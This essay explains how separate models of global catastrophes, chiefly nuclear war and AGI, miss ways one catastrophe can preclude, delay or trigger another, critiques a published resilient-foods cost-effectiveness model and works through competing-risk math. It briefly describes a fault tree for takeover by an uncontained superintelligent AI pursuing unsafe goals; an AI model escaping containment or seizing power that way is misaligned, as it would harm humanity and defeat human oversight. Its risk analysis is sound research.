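# What independent models of global catastrophes miss when one catastrophe can prevent another

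## How catastrophe risks are modelled one at a time

A global catastrophe is an event that does severe harm to human civilisation worldwide. The usual candidates are nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers often build a separate model for each to estimate how likely it is and how bad it would be. But an early catastrophe can prevent a later one, delay it, cause it or make it worse, and separate models leave out these effects. This omission leads them to understate the risk only under some conditions, although it is commonly thought to do so in general. Identifying those conditions requires knowing how the models work.

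### Catastrophes, and why anyone compares them

Authors disagree about how severe an event must be to count as a global catastrophe. In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum and Barrett (2018) cite one definition that requires the death of a quarter of humanity and another that sets the minimum between ten thousand and ten million deaths. They consider such cut-offs arbitrary. US law gives no number and refers to events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US Department of Homeland Security, uses that wording.

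An existential catastrophe is worse. It means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could achieve. US law counts only extinction, but most researchers also count the loss of potential, and including it makes a large difference for AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction and irreversible collapse from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and have no realistic way to get it back. They might go on living, and even live well, so a count of deaths would not capture the loss.

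Much of the worry about AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human intellectual tasks at least as well as people. AGI might pursue goals that conflict with human interests, or people might use it to do great harm.

Nuclear war and AGI have little in common. According to Willis and colleagues, a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions more through its after-effects, and the direct effects of the weapons are well understood. For AI, they found little empirical evidence about either likelihood or consequences. People compare the two because money and attention are limited, and a dollar spent on emergency food supplies cannot also be spent on AI safety research. Baum and Barrett compare the choice to packing a knapsack, where each possible action has a cost and an effect on the risk, and the goal is to find the set of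 actions that lowers the risk most within the budget.

Many analysts compare catastrophes by long-term loss, the share of humanity's expected future value that a catastrophe removes, apart from the immediate deaths. Baum and Barrett describe three possible outcomes after a global catastrophe. Extinction removes all later value. Survival without recovery, in which a smaller population lives on until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, removes much of it. Recovery removes comparatively little, unless the catastrophe delays something much larger, such as the settlement of space. They criticise the philosopher Derek Parfit for treating the death of 99% of humanity as a far smaller matter than extinction, because this assumes that the remaining 1% would soon rebuild. Estimates of the long-term loss from a nuclear war depend heavily on whether the survivors would recover, and Baum and Barrett call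 the aftermath of catastrophes the largest area of uncertainty in the field.

### What a submodel computes

A submodel is the part of a larger risk model that deals with one catastrophe. It starts from a hazard rate *h*, the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The modeller also chooses a time horizon of *T* years and estimates the loss *L* if the event occurs. With a constant hazard rate, the chance that the event happens at some point within the horizon is

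P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

because (1 − h)^T is the chance of getting through every one of those years without it. The expected loss is P × L. The modeller then repeats the calculation with some intervention in place, one that lowers either the hazard rate or the loss, and the difference between the two expected losses is the benefit of the intervention.

In an invented example, nuclear war has a hazard rate of 0.525% a year, which gives a 10% chance of war over 20 years. If a war would remove 20% of humanity's future value, the expected loss is 2%. A programme of emergency food production helps survivors rebuild and cuts the loss from 20% to 15%, so the expected loss falls to 1.5%, a gain of half a percentage point. For AGI, the chance of catastrophe over the same 20 years is 20% and the loss is 50%, so the expected loss is 10%. Safety research that lowers the chance to 19% reduces the expected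 loss to 9.5%, also a gain of half a point. Each gain is calculated without using any figures from the other risk, and because the two gains are equal, the cheaper programme is the better buy.

Baum and Barrett give a shorter formula for the last step:

expected cost-effectiveness = (P without the action − P with the action) ÷ cost × X

Here X is the severity of a global catastrophe. If X is the same for every catastrophe, it drops out of any comparison between two actions, which is convenient when the stakes may be astronomically large. The paper concedes that the formula therefore does not distinguish between catastrophes of different severity. The formula also cannot represent the food programme above, which changes the loss but not the probability.

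The quality of the inputs varies widely. Willis and colleagues use an annual probability of 0.0067% for a supereruption, based on the geological record. That is about one every 15,000 years, or roughly a 0.2% chance over three decades. An asteroid about three kilometres across hits Earth about once in ten million years. The estimates they collected for the probability of nuclear war in the 21st century range from negligible to more than 80%.

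There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so modellers usually break the event into conditions. Baum and Barrett describe a fault tree, a diagram of everything that has to go wrong, for a takeover by an AI much more intelligent than people. In one branch, people build the system and fail to contain it. In the other, the system uses its power catastrophically because nobody managed to give it safe goals and nothing deters it. Catastrophe requires both branches. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a model conjunctive when the disaster needs every condition, which means the disaster can be no more likely than the least likely condition. A list of separate catastrophes is disjunctive. Any one of them is enough for disaster, so the overall probability is at least that of the most likely one.

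A single figure for each of these uncertain inputs would suggest far more knowledge than anyone has, so modellers often use Monte Carlo sampling. They describe each input by a range of values, some more probable than others. A computer then draws one value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. This produces a spread of results, from which modellers can calculate an average or the fraction of runs in which one programme beats another. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) uses this method to compare food production that could survive a nuclear winter with AGI safety work. Sampling accounts for uncertainty about the inputs, but it cannot add a connection between two catastrophes that the modeller left out of the equations.

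### Putting two submodels together

Suppose that the two submodels give a 10% chance of nuclear war and a 20% chance of an AGI catastrophe over the same period. To find the chance of both, one needs a conditional probability: the chance of an AGI catastrophe given that a nuclear war happens. In symbols, with N for nuclear war and A for the AGI catastrophe,

P(N and A) = P(N) × P(A given N)

This is always true. Independence is the additional assumption that one catastrophe does not change the probability of the other, so P(A given N) equals P(A). The chance of both is then 10% × 20% = 2%, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

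| | AGI catastrophe | No AGI catastrophe | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| No nuclear war | 18% | 72% | 90% |
| Sum | 20% | 80% | 100% |

Total risk is the probability that at least one of the catastrophes considered occurs in the period. Here it is 2% + 8% + 18% = 28%. Adding the two risks would give 30%, because it counts the 2% twice. It is quicker to multiply the chances of escaping each catastrophe and subtract the result from one: 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. This method works for any number of independent catastrophes.

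The 2% covers histories with both a nuclear war and an AGI catastrophe within the period. In some of them the war comes first, and someone must then build AGI in what is left of the industrial economy. Assuming independence means treating this as exactly as likely as building AGI in a world at peace.

The 20% is also ambiguous. It may be an isolated probability, meaning the chance of an AGI catastrophe in a world without the other catastrophes, or an actual probability, meaning the chance in the real world, where a war may come first. The distinction matters little if the catastrophes are independent, which may be why people often give estimates without saying which they mean.

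Outside this field, *Limits of Risk Predictability in a Cascading Alternating Renewal Process Model* (2017) attributes systematic underestimates of worst cases in economic crashes, natural disasters and terrorist attacks partly to the assumption that risks are independent. In most of these cases, one failure sets off the next, so the lesson does not automatically apply when one event destroys the preconditions for another.

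### Why modellers keep the risks apart

Part of the reason is the division of labour. Willis and colleagues had different people work on each of six hazards, with two on nuclear war and another two on AI, and wrote a chapter on each. The research literature is also largely divided by hazard. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) grouped publications by shared references and found ten clusters, including AI, climate change and pandemics. They write that early work assessed each large hazard separately, and name Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) as one of the clearest statements of that approach. Later authors have criticised the approach as siloed. Still, an expert on how magma chambers fail has no particular insight into how AI systems acquire their goals, and a model that combined the two hazards would need both kinds of knowledge.

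The larger obstacle is a lack of data. Willis and colleagues chose not to make probabilities their main product because, in their view, the evidence is sparse for many of the hazards and the processes behind them are too different for a single number to be informative. Evidence about combinations is scarcer still, since nobody has observed AI research after a nuclear war. Modelling combinations also requires many more estimates. Six catastrophes need only six probabilities if they are assumed to be independent, but without that assumption it takes 63 to describe every possible combination, and more to account for the order in which they occur.

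Independence is a sensible starting assumption, and for some pairs, such as asteroid impacts and pandemics over the next few decades, it is probably close enough. It becomes a problem when estimating total risk. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, as printed in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, requires expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years and, where feasible, a separate likelihood for each threat. The separate likelihoods do not determine the cumulative risk. Baum and Barrett began with a list of risks and a list of remedies, and ended by recommending that analysts study systems of risks together.

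### How one catastrophe can bear on another

Five kinds of connection cover most of the cases:

- Preclusion: one catastrophe makes another impossible, for good or for the period studied. A nuclear war that destroys the chip factories and power grids on which AI development depends could rule out an AGI catastrophe for decades.
- Delay: one catastrophe moves another to a later date. If a pandemic stops AI research for ten years, an AGI catastrophe due in year 15 happens in year 25, and a model with a 20-year horizon records it as prevented.
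- Triggering: one catastrophe causes another or makes it more likely. Willis and colleagues give the example of a pandemic severe enough to raise the risk of conflict, and with it the risk of nuclear war.
- Common cause: some condition changes the probability of several catastrophes at once. Hostility between great powers makes nuclear war more likely and may also push rival states to deploy AI before it is safe.
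- Changed harm: an earlier catastrophe alters how much damage a later one does. A new disease would probably kill a larger share of people who had already lost their hospitals and food reserves in a war.

These connections affect the estimates in different ways. Preclusion and delay lower the chance of the later catastrophe within the period, while triggering raises it. A common cause makes two catastrophes tend to occur in the same histories, even if neither affects the other. Changed harm can alter the expected loss without changing any probability.

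Two catastrophes can also be connected in several of these ways at once. A nuclear war might wreck the AI industry in the countries that fought it and convince the surviving powers that they urgently need military AI, so the same war could make an AI catastrophe less likely through preclusion and more likely through triggering.

The earlier event does not have to be a catastrophe. Baum and Barrett point out that a highly capable AI with safe goals might help prevent other disasters. The decision to launch one therefore depends partly on how dangerous the world would be without it, which a submodel of AI risk alone does not cover.

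## A published model that put nuclear war and AGI in separate universes

Denkenberger and colleagues used real estimates to make a comparison like the invented one above. They asked whether donors who care about humanity's long-term future should spend more on foods that need little sunlight or on AGI safety. They built a submodel for each and treated the two as independent, but wrote that the submodels should depend on each other.

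### The submodel for nuclear war and food

Smoke from a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could block the sun for five to ten years. The world stores about half a year's food, and by one estimate cited in the paper, about 90% of the people who survived the war would then die. Resilient foods are foods people could still produce, such as mushrooms, seaweed, protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, and crops from simple greenhouses in the tropics. The money would pay for planning and research before any war.

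In outline, the submodel calculates

gain per dollar = annual probability × years of usefulness × long-term loss × share of loss averted ÷ cost

The model then subtracts a little for moral hazard, the possibility that governments keep larger nuclear arsenals because they know of a backup food supply. It does the calculation once for full-scale nuclear war and once for smaller shocks that suddenly cut world food production by about 10%, such as a regional nuclear war or a large volcanic eruption, then adds the two results to get the total gain.

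There are two versions. David Denkenberger chose the inputs for the survey version, partly from a survey of researchers, and his co-author Anders Sandberg supplied those for the expert version. The averages differ a good deal:

| Input (average) | Survey version | Expert version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years of usefulness | 20 | about 75 |
| Chance of full-scale nuclear war per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
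| Long-term loss from such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss averted | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of a 10% food shortfall per year | 3% | 0.9% |
| Long-term loss from such a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss averted | 30% | 30% |

In the survey version, one year of preparedness for nuclear war is worth 0.6% × 42% × 30%, or just under 0.08% of humanity's future value. Preparedness for the smaller shortfalls adds about 0.12%. The total matches the paper's average of 0.2% for each year sooner that preparation happens. The paper's figure for the expert version is 0.008%, about 25 times smaller, mainly because Sandberg expects much smaller long-term losses.

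Each average summarizes a wide range of values. Most inputs have lognormal distributions, with a long tail of high values, so the average can be far above the median. The annual probability of nuclear war has a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and is easy to update as years pass without a war. The survey version starts from an estimate for inadvertent war, in which one side launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack, and adjusts it for 47 years without one. Sandberg's figure comes from 77 years without any nuclear war. Neither estimate includes wars involving China.

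The survey went to 32 researchers, and eight replied. Two had co-written the paper, and half were affiliated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), an organisation that works on resilient foods. The paper lists this among the likely sources of bias. Each run of the model uses one of the eight answers, picked at random, so the 42% loss from nuclear war, one of the most influential numbers in the model, is the average of eight people's opinions.

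### The submodel for AGI

Both versions use the same AGI submodel, adapted from work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project and two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It starts with two estimates of the long-term loss from AGI. The first multiplies the total existential risk over the next 100 years, which averages 16%, by AGI's share of that risk, which averages 26%, to get about 4%. The second is a direct estimate that averages 8%. The first estimate gets two-thirds of the weight, on the grounds that splitting a question into steps forces more thought, and the combined figure is about 5.5%.

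The rest of the submodel estimates the effect of one more researcher. The authors expect about 500 people to be working on AGI safety by the time anyone develops dangerous systems, and they guess that doubling the total amount of work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. On average, each of the 500 additional researchers would therefore avert 0.006% of the bad outcomes. The first would avert about 1.4 times the average, because returns diminish. A new recruit also draws others into the field, which multiplies the effect by 2.3. Each career costs $6 million, and the authors assume that AGI safety will receive $3 billion in any case.

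The 3% estimate ranges from 0.1% to 10%, which shows how little anyone knew about the productivity of safety research. Both submodels rest on such judgements, and the comparison divides one submodel's result by the other's.

### What the comparison found

Because returns diminish, the first dollars spent on resilient foods are worth much more than the last, so Denkenberger and colleagues report three results for each version. The ratios compare the average gain per dollar from foods with that from AGI safety, and the confidence is the share of runs in which foods had the higher gain per dollar.

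| Spending on foods | Survey version: ratio | Survey version: confidence | Expert version: ratio | Expert version: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar now | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| Average over $100 million | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 3 or 4 | 93% |

The last ratio is 3 in the paper's text but 4 in its table. Sandberg's version has lower ratios but higher confidence because his ranges are narrower. His estimate of the gain from foods varies by a factor of 30 between the 5th and 95th percentiles, compared with 1,000 in the survey version and 500 for AGI safety.

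These figures match the published abstract of Denkenberger and colleagues. The preprint's abstract gives slightly higher ones, from 86% to 99%, probably because it predates a change to the nuclear estimates. Critics had objected that the estimated probability of nuclear war did not account for the decades without one. ALLFED did not consider this a mistake but lowered the estimate anyway, and reported that foods remained highly competitive with AGI safety.

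The paper tested the result's robustness by moving inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges until AGI safety became the better use of the next dollar. This took three inputs in the survey version and five in the expert version. Neither this test nor the sampling changed the model's equations, which treat nuclear war and AGI as independent, so the 98% confidence holds only if that assumption does.

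### The separate universes

Denkenberger and colleagues reject that assumption themselves. In their discussion of model uncertainty, they compare their method to studying "two separate universes", one for each kind of catastrophe. In reality both would happen in the same universe, and each should affect how likely and how harmful the other is. They give the example of a nuclear war that makes civilisation collapse before AGI exists, so that nobody ever develops it. They conclude that the submodels should be dependent, but they consider the interactions too complex to model rigorously without further work, for which they suggest agent-based models, among other approaches.

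The paper says that a war of this kind would greatly influence the future impacts of AGI, "positive or negative". The phrase is loose, but on any reading it leaves the direction of the influence open. Humanity would escape an AGI catastrophe but also lose whatever good AGI might have done. The paper does not say that assuming independence understates the risk.

The model produces a gain for each programme and a ratio between them, but no total risk, so assuming independence can distort the ratio rather than make a total too low. If a war might come first and prevent AGI, some safety research would be guarding against a catastrophe that was never going to happen, and foods would look better by comparison. But foods that keep civilisation going after a war also keep AGI possible, which offsets part of their gain.

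The example also fits poorly with the case for resilient foods. Elsewhere, the paper says that most infrastructure and industry would still function after a catastrophe that blocked the sun, and several of the foods depend on this. A world that can still build and run factories for bacterial protein has probably not permanently lost the ability to develop AI. The wars that permanently prevent AGI would then mostly be those in which the food effort failed or never began.

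### Where the submodels touch anyway

No equation links the submodels, but each has inputs that depend on the other catastrophe. The survey is the clearest case. Its introduction lists the ways a catastrophe could reduce humanity's potential, including "worse values being placed into artificial general intelligence". Respondents who followed this wording included some AGI catastrophes in their estimates of the harm from nuclear war.

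That can lead to double counting. Suppose there is a 10% chance of nuclear war, and after such a war a 10% chance that people build an AGI with worse values and lose everything humanity could have achieved. This sequence has a probability of 1%, so the expected loss is 1% of the future's value. The foods submodel counts this loss as harm from nuclear war, and the AGI submodel may well count it as harm from AGI, in which case adding the two submodels' losses counts it twice. It can still be correct to credit both programmes with preventing the loss, since either a better recovery from the war or a safer AGI could have averted it. But a donor who paid for both would get less than the sum of their separate benefits, because those benefits overlap.

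The wording also presupposes that people develop AGI after a nuclear war, but in the separate-universes example they never do. Both outcomes are possible. A model of one shared world would need a probability for each, but this model includes neither.

A different problem affects the 4% estimate of AGI risk, which is a share of total existential risk. If that total describes the real world, where a nuclear war may come first, the AGI share is an actual probability and already accounts for preclusion. Lowering it for wars would count the same effect twice. The direct estimate of 8% could be either an actual or an isolated probability, and the paper does not specify which. The weighted average of the two estimates may therefore combine different quantities.

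The AGI submodel's total for existential risk should also be large enough to include the losses in the foods submodel, and in the survey version it does not seem to be. At 0.6% a year, the chance of a nuclear war within 50 years is about 26%. If a war would destroy 42% of the value of humanity's future, the expected loss is 11%. A 10% food shortfall has a 78% chance of happening in the same 50 years, and its 13% loss adds another 10%. The combined expected loss is about 21% in 50 years, but the AGI submodel puts existential risk from all causes at only 16% over 100 years. The comparison is rough, because a long-term loss can include damage that falls short of an existential catastrophe, but it is still hard to believe both numbers. In the expert version, the corresponding loss is under 2%, which fits easily within the total.

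The model deliberately includes one dependence between the risks. It counts AGI risk over 100 years but the benefits of preparing foods for an agricultural catastrophe over a shorter period, partly because AGI would end the foods' usefulness, either by destroying humanity or by providing far better technology for surviving such a catastrophe. The model does not let a nuclear war end the benefits of AGI safety research in the same way.

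Even this dependence is incomplete, because neither submodel contains a date for AGI. The survey version takes its years of usefulness from a 2016 paper on the cost-effectiveness of such foods, and Sandberg's takes them from the rate at which industry replaces its infrastructure. Both draw those years separately from the AGI risk, so a single run can combine foods that stay useful for 150 years, which suggests that AGI is late or unimportant, with a high probability that AGI destroys humanity this century.

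The foods submodel also includes triggering. The paper says that a 10% food shortfall could lead to instability and full-scale nuclear war, which is one reason to expect a long-term loss from such a modest shock. It also considers whether one nuclear war could preclude another, since the first might use up most of the warheads or damage civilisation so badly that nobody could fight a second. The paper avoids that problem by assuming, when it updates the probability for future years, that no war has happened yet.

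### The Unjournal's reviewers and the authors' reply

The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, asked three specialists to assess the paper. They gave it overall ratings of 40, 65 and 80 out of 100. Anca Hanea, an applied probabilist at the University of Melbourne, gave the highest rating. Hanea (2023), in *Evaluation 2 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"*, asked whether the authors meant "independent" in the probabilistic sense, and whether any hidden variables influence both submodels.

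Independence can mean two things in a model of this kind. One is that the catastrophes are independent of each other. If that is false, the average gains and their ratio are wrong. The other is that the estimates are independent, which means that a run with a high probability of war is no more likely than any other run to have a high AGI risk. If only that is false, the averages and their ratio stay the same but the confidence changes.

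If nobody knows how severe hostility between great powers, the earlier example of a common cause, will become, the gains from foods and from AGI safety would tend to rise and fall together across runs. AGI safety would then overtake foods less often, and confidence in foods would increase. A hidden variable therefore does not necessarily weaken the paper's conclusion, although one that affected the two gains in opposite directions would.

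In their reply, Denkenberger and colleagues did not say which sense they meant. They wrote that they expected nuclear risk and AGI to interact in "a myriad of ways". As examples, they asked whether armed forces will use AI in nuclear command and control, and how that would change the probability of war. They also asked how many chip factories a war would destroy and which ones, whether there would be more pressure afterwards to use autonomous systems, and what data people would have for training AI. They said that a rigorous treatment would have needed a considerable section of its own, and that they had mentioned independence so that readers would know about the simplification.

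Their examples include both preclusion and triggering, and AI in nuclear command could change the probability of war long before anyone builds AGI. These are all effects of AI on nuclear war or of nuclear war on AI. The list contains no common cause, which is the kind of hidden variable Hanea asked about.

Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst who gave the rating of 40, called the assumption awkward but did not think it a major limitation. Bates pointed out that the model needed the assumption only because it compared foods with AGI safety instead of with doing nothing. This is true of the equations, but a study of foods alone would have the same underlying problem. It would still have to estimate how much of the future a nuclear war would destroy, which depends on what AGI would have done to that future without the war.

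Bates was more worried about the sensitivity analysis, which he thought hid a great deal of uncertainty about the model's structure. Hanea likewise asked how the structure was known to be robust, since apparently no other had been tested. The reply was that an earlier version had considered only the collapse of civilisation without recovery, and that the current one was more inclusive. That change improves the foods submodel but does not test the missing link to AGI.

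### The earlier paper on loss of industry

The same four authors had already used this design in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021). That paper compared AGI safety with preparing for a worldwide loss of electricity, which could follow an extreme solar storm, high-altitude nuclear explosions or a coordinated cyber attack. The preparations would cost roughly $30 million to $50 million and include backup shortwave radios and instructions for farming with hand tools and animals.

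The disaster and AGI again have separate submodels, which are connected only when the authors compare the results. In the version that uses a conference poll, the confidence that preparation beats AGI safety is 88% for the last dollar of the programme and more than 99% for the next dollar spent now. In Sandberg's version, the figures are 50% and 99%.

The paper therefore makes the same assumption, and its main text has no warning about separate universes. The assumption is harder to defend here because AI development cannot continue without electricity and industry. The conference version gives a near-total loss of industry an average probability of 0.3% a year, which is about 26% over a century.

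The authors were aware of the connection. They write that losing industry would significantly delay AGI, so any worse values the disaster had produced might fade before anyone could build them into an AGI. They use this delay to argue that losing industry might do less lasting harm, but they don't change the AGI submodel to match. They also mention that people might deliberately shut down the world's electricity to stop an AGI that had gone out of control, in which case the danger from AGI would cause the loss of industry.

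## How preclusion changes the probability of each catastrophe

If a nuclear war and an AGI catastrophe would each preclude the other, at most one of them can happen. Statisticians call such events competing risks. The formulas for competing risks show how much preclusion lowers the probability of each catastrophe, and why a modeller has to know whether an expert's probability or date already accounts for the other catastrophes.

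### Smallpox and the origin of competing risks

In the mid-18th century, during a debate over whether to make protection against smallpox compulsory, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli asked how many more people would reach each age if nobody died of the disease. *On the Mathematics of Competing Risks* (Birnbaum, 1979) traces the field to that question. Bernoulli had a table, based on records from the city of Breslau, of how many out of 1,300 newborns were still alive at each age. From such records he could at best learn who had died of smallpox, but not how long those people would have lived without it.

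He assumed that smallpox infects one in eight of the people who have not yet had it each year, and kills one in eight of those it infects. By age 20, according to his tables, about 96 of the 1,300 have died of smallpox and 606 of other causes, which leaves 598 alive. Without smallpox, 678 would be alive, only 80 more. The other 16 or so smallpox victims would have died of something else by then.

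The actual probability of dying from other causes by age 20 is therefore 606 out of 1,300, or 46.6%. The isolated probability, with smallpox removed, is 622 out of 1,300, or 47.8%. Statisticians often call the actual probability "crude" and the isolated probability "net."

Bernoulli implicitly assumed that people saved from smallpox were no more likely than anyone else to die of other causes. If smallpox mainly killed children who were already frail, eliminating it would save fewer lives than he thought. Birnbaum describes the same weakness in insurance policies for married couples. Actuaries usually treated the spouses' deaths as independent, although couples who live together face many of the same hazards.

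### Two catastrophes with constant hazard rates

The hazard rates so far have been chances per year. These are too coarse when the order of events matters, because two events can fall in the same year. In continuous time, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for *T* years at a constant hazard rate *a* is e^(−aT), which is very close to (1 − a)^T when *a* is small. The isolated probability of the catastrophe is therefore 1 − e^(−aT).

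Let *a* be the hazard rate of a civilisation-ending nuclear war and *b* that of an AGI catastrophe, and suppose that each makes the other impossible. For the war to come first, at time *t*, the world must get that far without either event, which has probability e^(−at) × e^(−bt) = e^(−(a+b)t). The war must then happen in the next instant *dt*, which has probability *a dt*. Multiplying these and adding up over every instant from 0 to *T* gives

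P(war first) = ∫₀ᵀ a e^(−(a+b)t) dt = a/(a+b) × (1 − e^(−(a+b)T))

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of the catastrophes happens within *T* years, and a/(a+b) is the war's share of it. Replacing a/(a+b) with b/(a+b) gives the actual probability of the AGI catastrophe.

As an illustration, take hazard rates of 0.6% a year for the war and 0.4% a year for the AGI catastrophe.

| Period | War: isolated | War: actual | AGI catastrophe: isolated | AGI catastrophe: actual | Either |
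|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 11.3% | 10.9% | 7.7% | 7.3% | 18.1% |
| 100 years | 45.1% | 37.9% | 33.0% | 25.3% | 63.2% |
| 500 years | 95.0% | 59.6% | 86.5% | 39.7% | 99.3% |

In a model that assumes independence, both catastrophes occur within 100 years in 45.1% × 33.0% = 14.9% of histories. The war comes first in 7.7% of histories and the AGI catastrophe in 7.2%. Preclusion removes the later event, so the probability of the AGI catastrophe falls by 7.7 percentage points and that of the war by 7.2. The probability of at least one catastrophe does not change, because each of these histories still contains one.

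The actual probability of the AGI catastrophe is almost a quarter lower than its isolated probability over a century, but only about 6% lower over 20 years, because even without preclusion few histories would contain both catastrophes in so short a time. However long the period, the actual probability cannot exceed 40%, because war happens first in the other 60% of histories.

If a modeller applied this correction to an estimate that already allowed for war, they would wrongly lower the AGI risk over the century from 25.3% to 19.3%.

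Real hazard rates change over time, although assuming they are constant makes the algebra easier. Preclusion lowers an event's probability more when the event tends to happen late. In Birnbaum's hypothetical medical study, every patient would develop a condition before the study ended if they stayed in it, and the chance of developing it rises steadily with time. Every patient would also drop out at a random moment before the end if the condition didn't develop first. The isolated probability of the condition is 100%, but the researchers would observe it in only a third of the patients.

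### Asking for a date "if nothing else happens first"

People who discuss AGI often ask each other when it will arrive. To keep other catastrophes out of the answer, many ask by what date AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, given that civilisation does not collapse for some other reason first. Scott Garrabrant's blog post *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* argues that this question does not mean what most people think it means.

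Garrabrant imagines a forecaster, Alice, who thinks that, ignoring everything else, AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years. She also thinks that without AGI, an extinction-level nuclear war would certainly happen within the same 100 years, again with equal probability at any time. The two dates are independent, and whichever event happens first prevents the other. If Alice ignores war, her median date for AGI is 50 years away. To answer the question as worded, she has to consider only futures in which AGI comes before the war, which makes early dates more likely. AGI due in year 10 has a 90% chance of preceding the war, compared with 10% for AGI due in year 90.

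Garrabrant gives the conditional median as 33 years, but 33 years is the mean. With *t* as a fraction of the century, the probability density of AGI's date in these futures is 2(1 − t), so the chance that AGI has arrived by *t* is 1 − (1 − t)². Setting this to one half gives t = 1 − 1/√2 = 0.293, or about 29 years. The mean is ∫ 2t(1 − t) dt = 1/3, or about 33 years. The error does not weaken the argument, since the true median is even further from 50 years.

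Alice could also give the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, allowing for the possibility of war. The probability of AGI by time t is then t − t²/2, which reaches 50% only at the end of the century. With the same beliefs, Alice could therefore answer 29, 50 or 100 years, depending on how she understands the question.

The effect on the conditional date is even odder when hazard rates are constant. If the AGI catastrophe has a hazard of 0.4% a year, its median date in isolation is 173 years away. Among futures in which it happens before any war, with a war hazard of 0.6% a year, the median is 69 years. If the war hazard rises to 1.6%, the conditional median falls to 35 years, even though the AGI hazard is unchanged, because the added risk of war prevents a larger share of late AGI catastrophes than of early ones.

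A commenter on the post gave another example of the problem. Suppose someone expects people to land on another planet in 50 years, unless an economic or environmental disaster delays them. The worse the disaster, the later the expected landing. But once the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe, the condition that no catastrophe occurs excludes it, and the expected date suddenly becomes earlier.

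Garrabrant proposes a different procedure. Alice draws a future at random from her beliefs. If it ends in nuclear war in year 30, she discards it and draws another, but only from futures in which neither AGI nor any catastrophe has happened before year 30. If the new future ends in war in year 45, she draws again from those in which nothing has happened before year 45, and so on until a future ends in AGI. The AGI dates from many such runs form her new distribution. Under ordinary conditioning she would start again from year 0 after each war, and could replace a war in year 30 with an AGI in year 5. Garrabrant's procedure never replaces a war with an earlier event, and for Alice it produces a median of 50 years, the same as if she had ignored war from the start.

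Garrabrant's procedure works for Alice because her two dates are independent. Another commenter objected that the development of AGI and the causes of nuclear war may be correlated, for instance because both depend on politics or on the rate of technological progress, and that it is then unclear what the procedure measures. Suppose that in six out of ten futures, a rivalry between great powers leads to nuclear war in year 10, and without the war it would have led to AGI in year 20. In the other four, there is no rivalry and no war, and AGI arrives in year 60. If the war were prevented but the rivalry remained, the median date for AGI would be year 20. The procedure instead redraws each future that ends in war until it gets one without war, so AGI always arrives in year 60, 40 years later than that median.

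The commenter suggests the simpler approach of asking Alice what she would predict about AGI if other considerations were removed from her model. In this example, she would say year 20, but only if she knows that the rivalry stays. If she removes the rivalry along with the war it causes, her answer goes back to year 60. An isolated probability is not well defined until someone specifies what is removed from the world.

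### The condition in surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey of AI researchers includes a condition of this kind in its main question about dates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents estimate when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 round, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), they had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." On that assumption, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2047.

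The latest round took place in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), published on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the 50% date has moved to 2042, based on 1,580 respondents. Before the results came out, AI Impacts wrote that it had used almost identical questions every year, apart from small edits to task descriptions and some additions. The 2042 date therefore very probably also assumes undisrupted science.

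The wording allows two readings. A respondent might imagine a world without wars and other disruptions, and give an isolated date. Or the respondent might consider only the real futures in which no disruption happens before the machines arrive, and give a date that is too early, as Alice would. Garrabrant believes most people do the first without noticing. One commenter agreed, and doubted that better wording would change survey results much. Another expected that dropping the condition would cause a problem, because some people would still ignore war while more literal-minded ones would adjust for it, and the average would mix the two.

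If most respondents do imagine a world without disruptions, 2042 is roughly an isolated date. It is then suitable for a model that deals with war separately, but it is not a forecast for the real world. The correction for war is small, though. Suppose machine intelligence has a constant hazard rate that gives it a 50% chance over the 18 years from the survey to 2042. With a 0.6% annual chance of a war that would prevent it, the probability by 2042 falls to about 48%. The assumption of no disruptions also excludes lesser ones, such as a long depression that slows research without stopping it, and allowing for these would lower the figure further.

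### How the correction depends on AGI's date

A constant hazard rate is a reasonable first guess for nuclear war but a poor one for an AGI catastrophe, which cannot happen before someone builds AGI. It is more realistic to give AGI an arrival date and calculate the chance that a war comes first. If AGI is *D* years away and the hazard rate for war is 0.6% a year, that chance is 1 − e^(−0.006D). This is 3% if AGI is 5 years away, 11% if it is 20 and 26% if it is 50.

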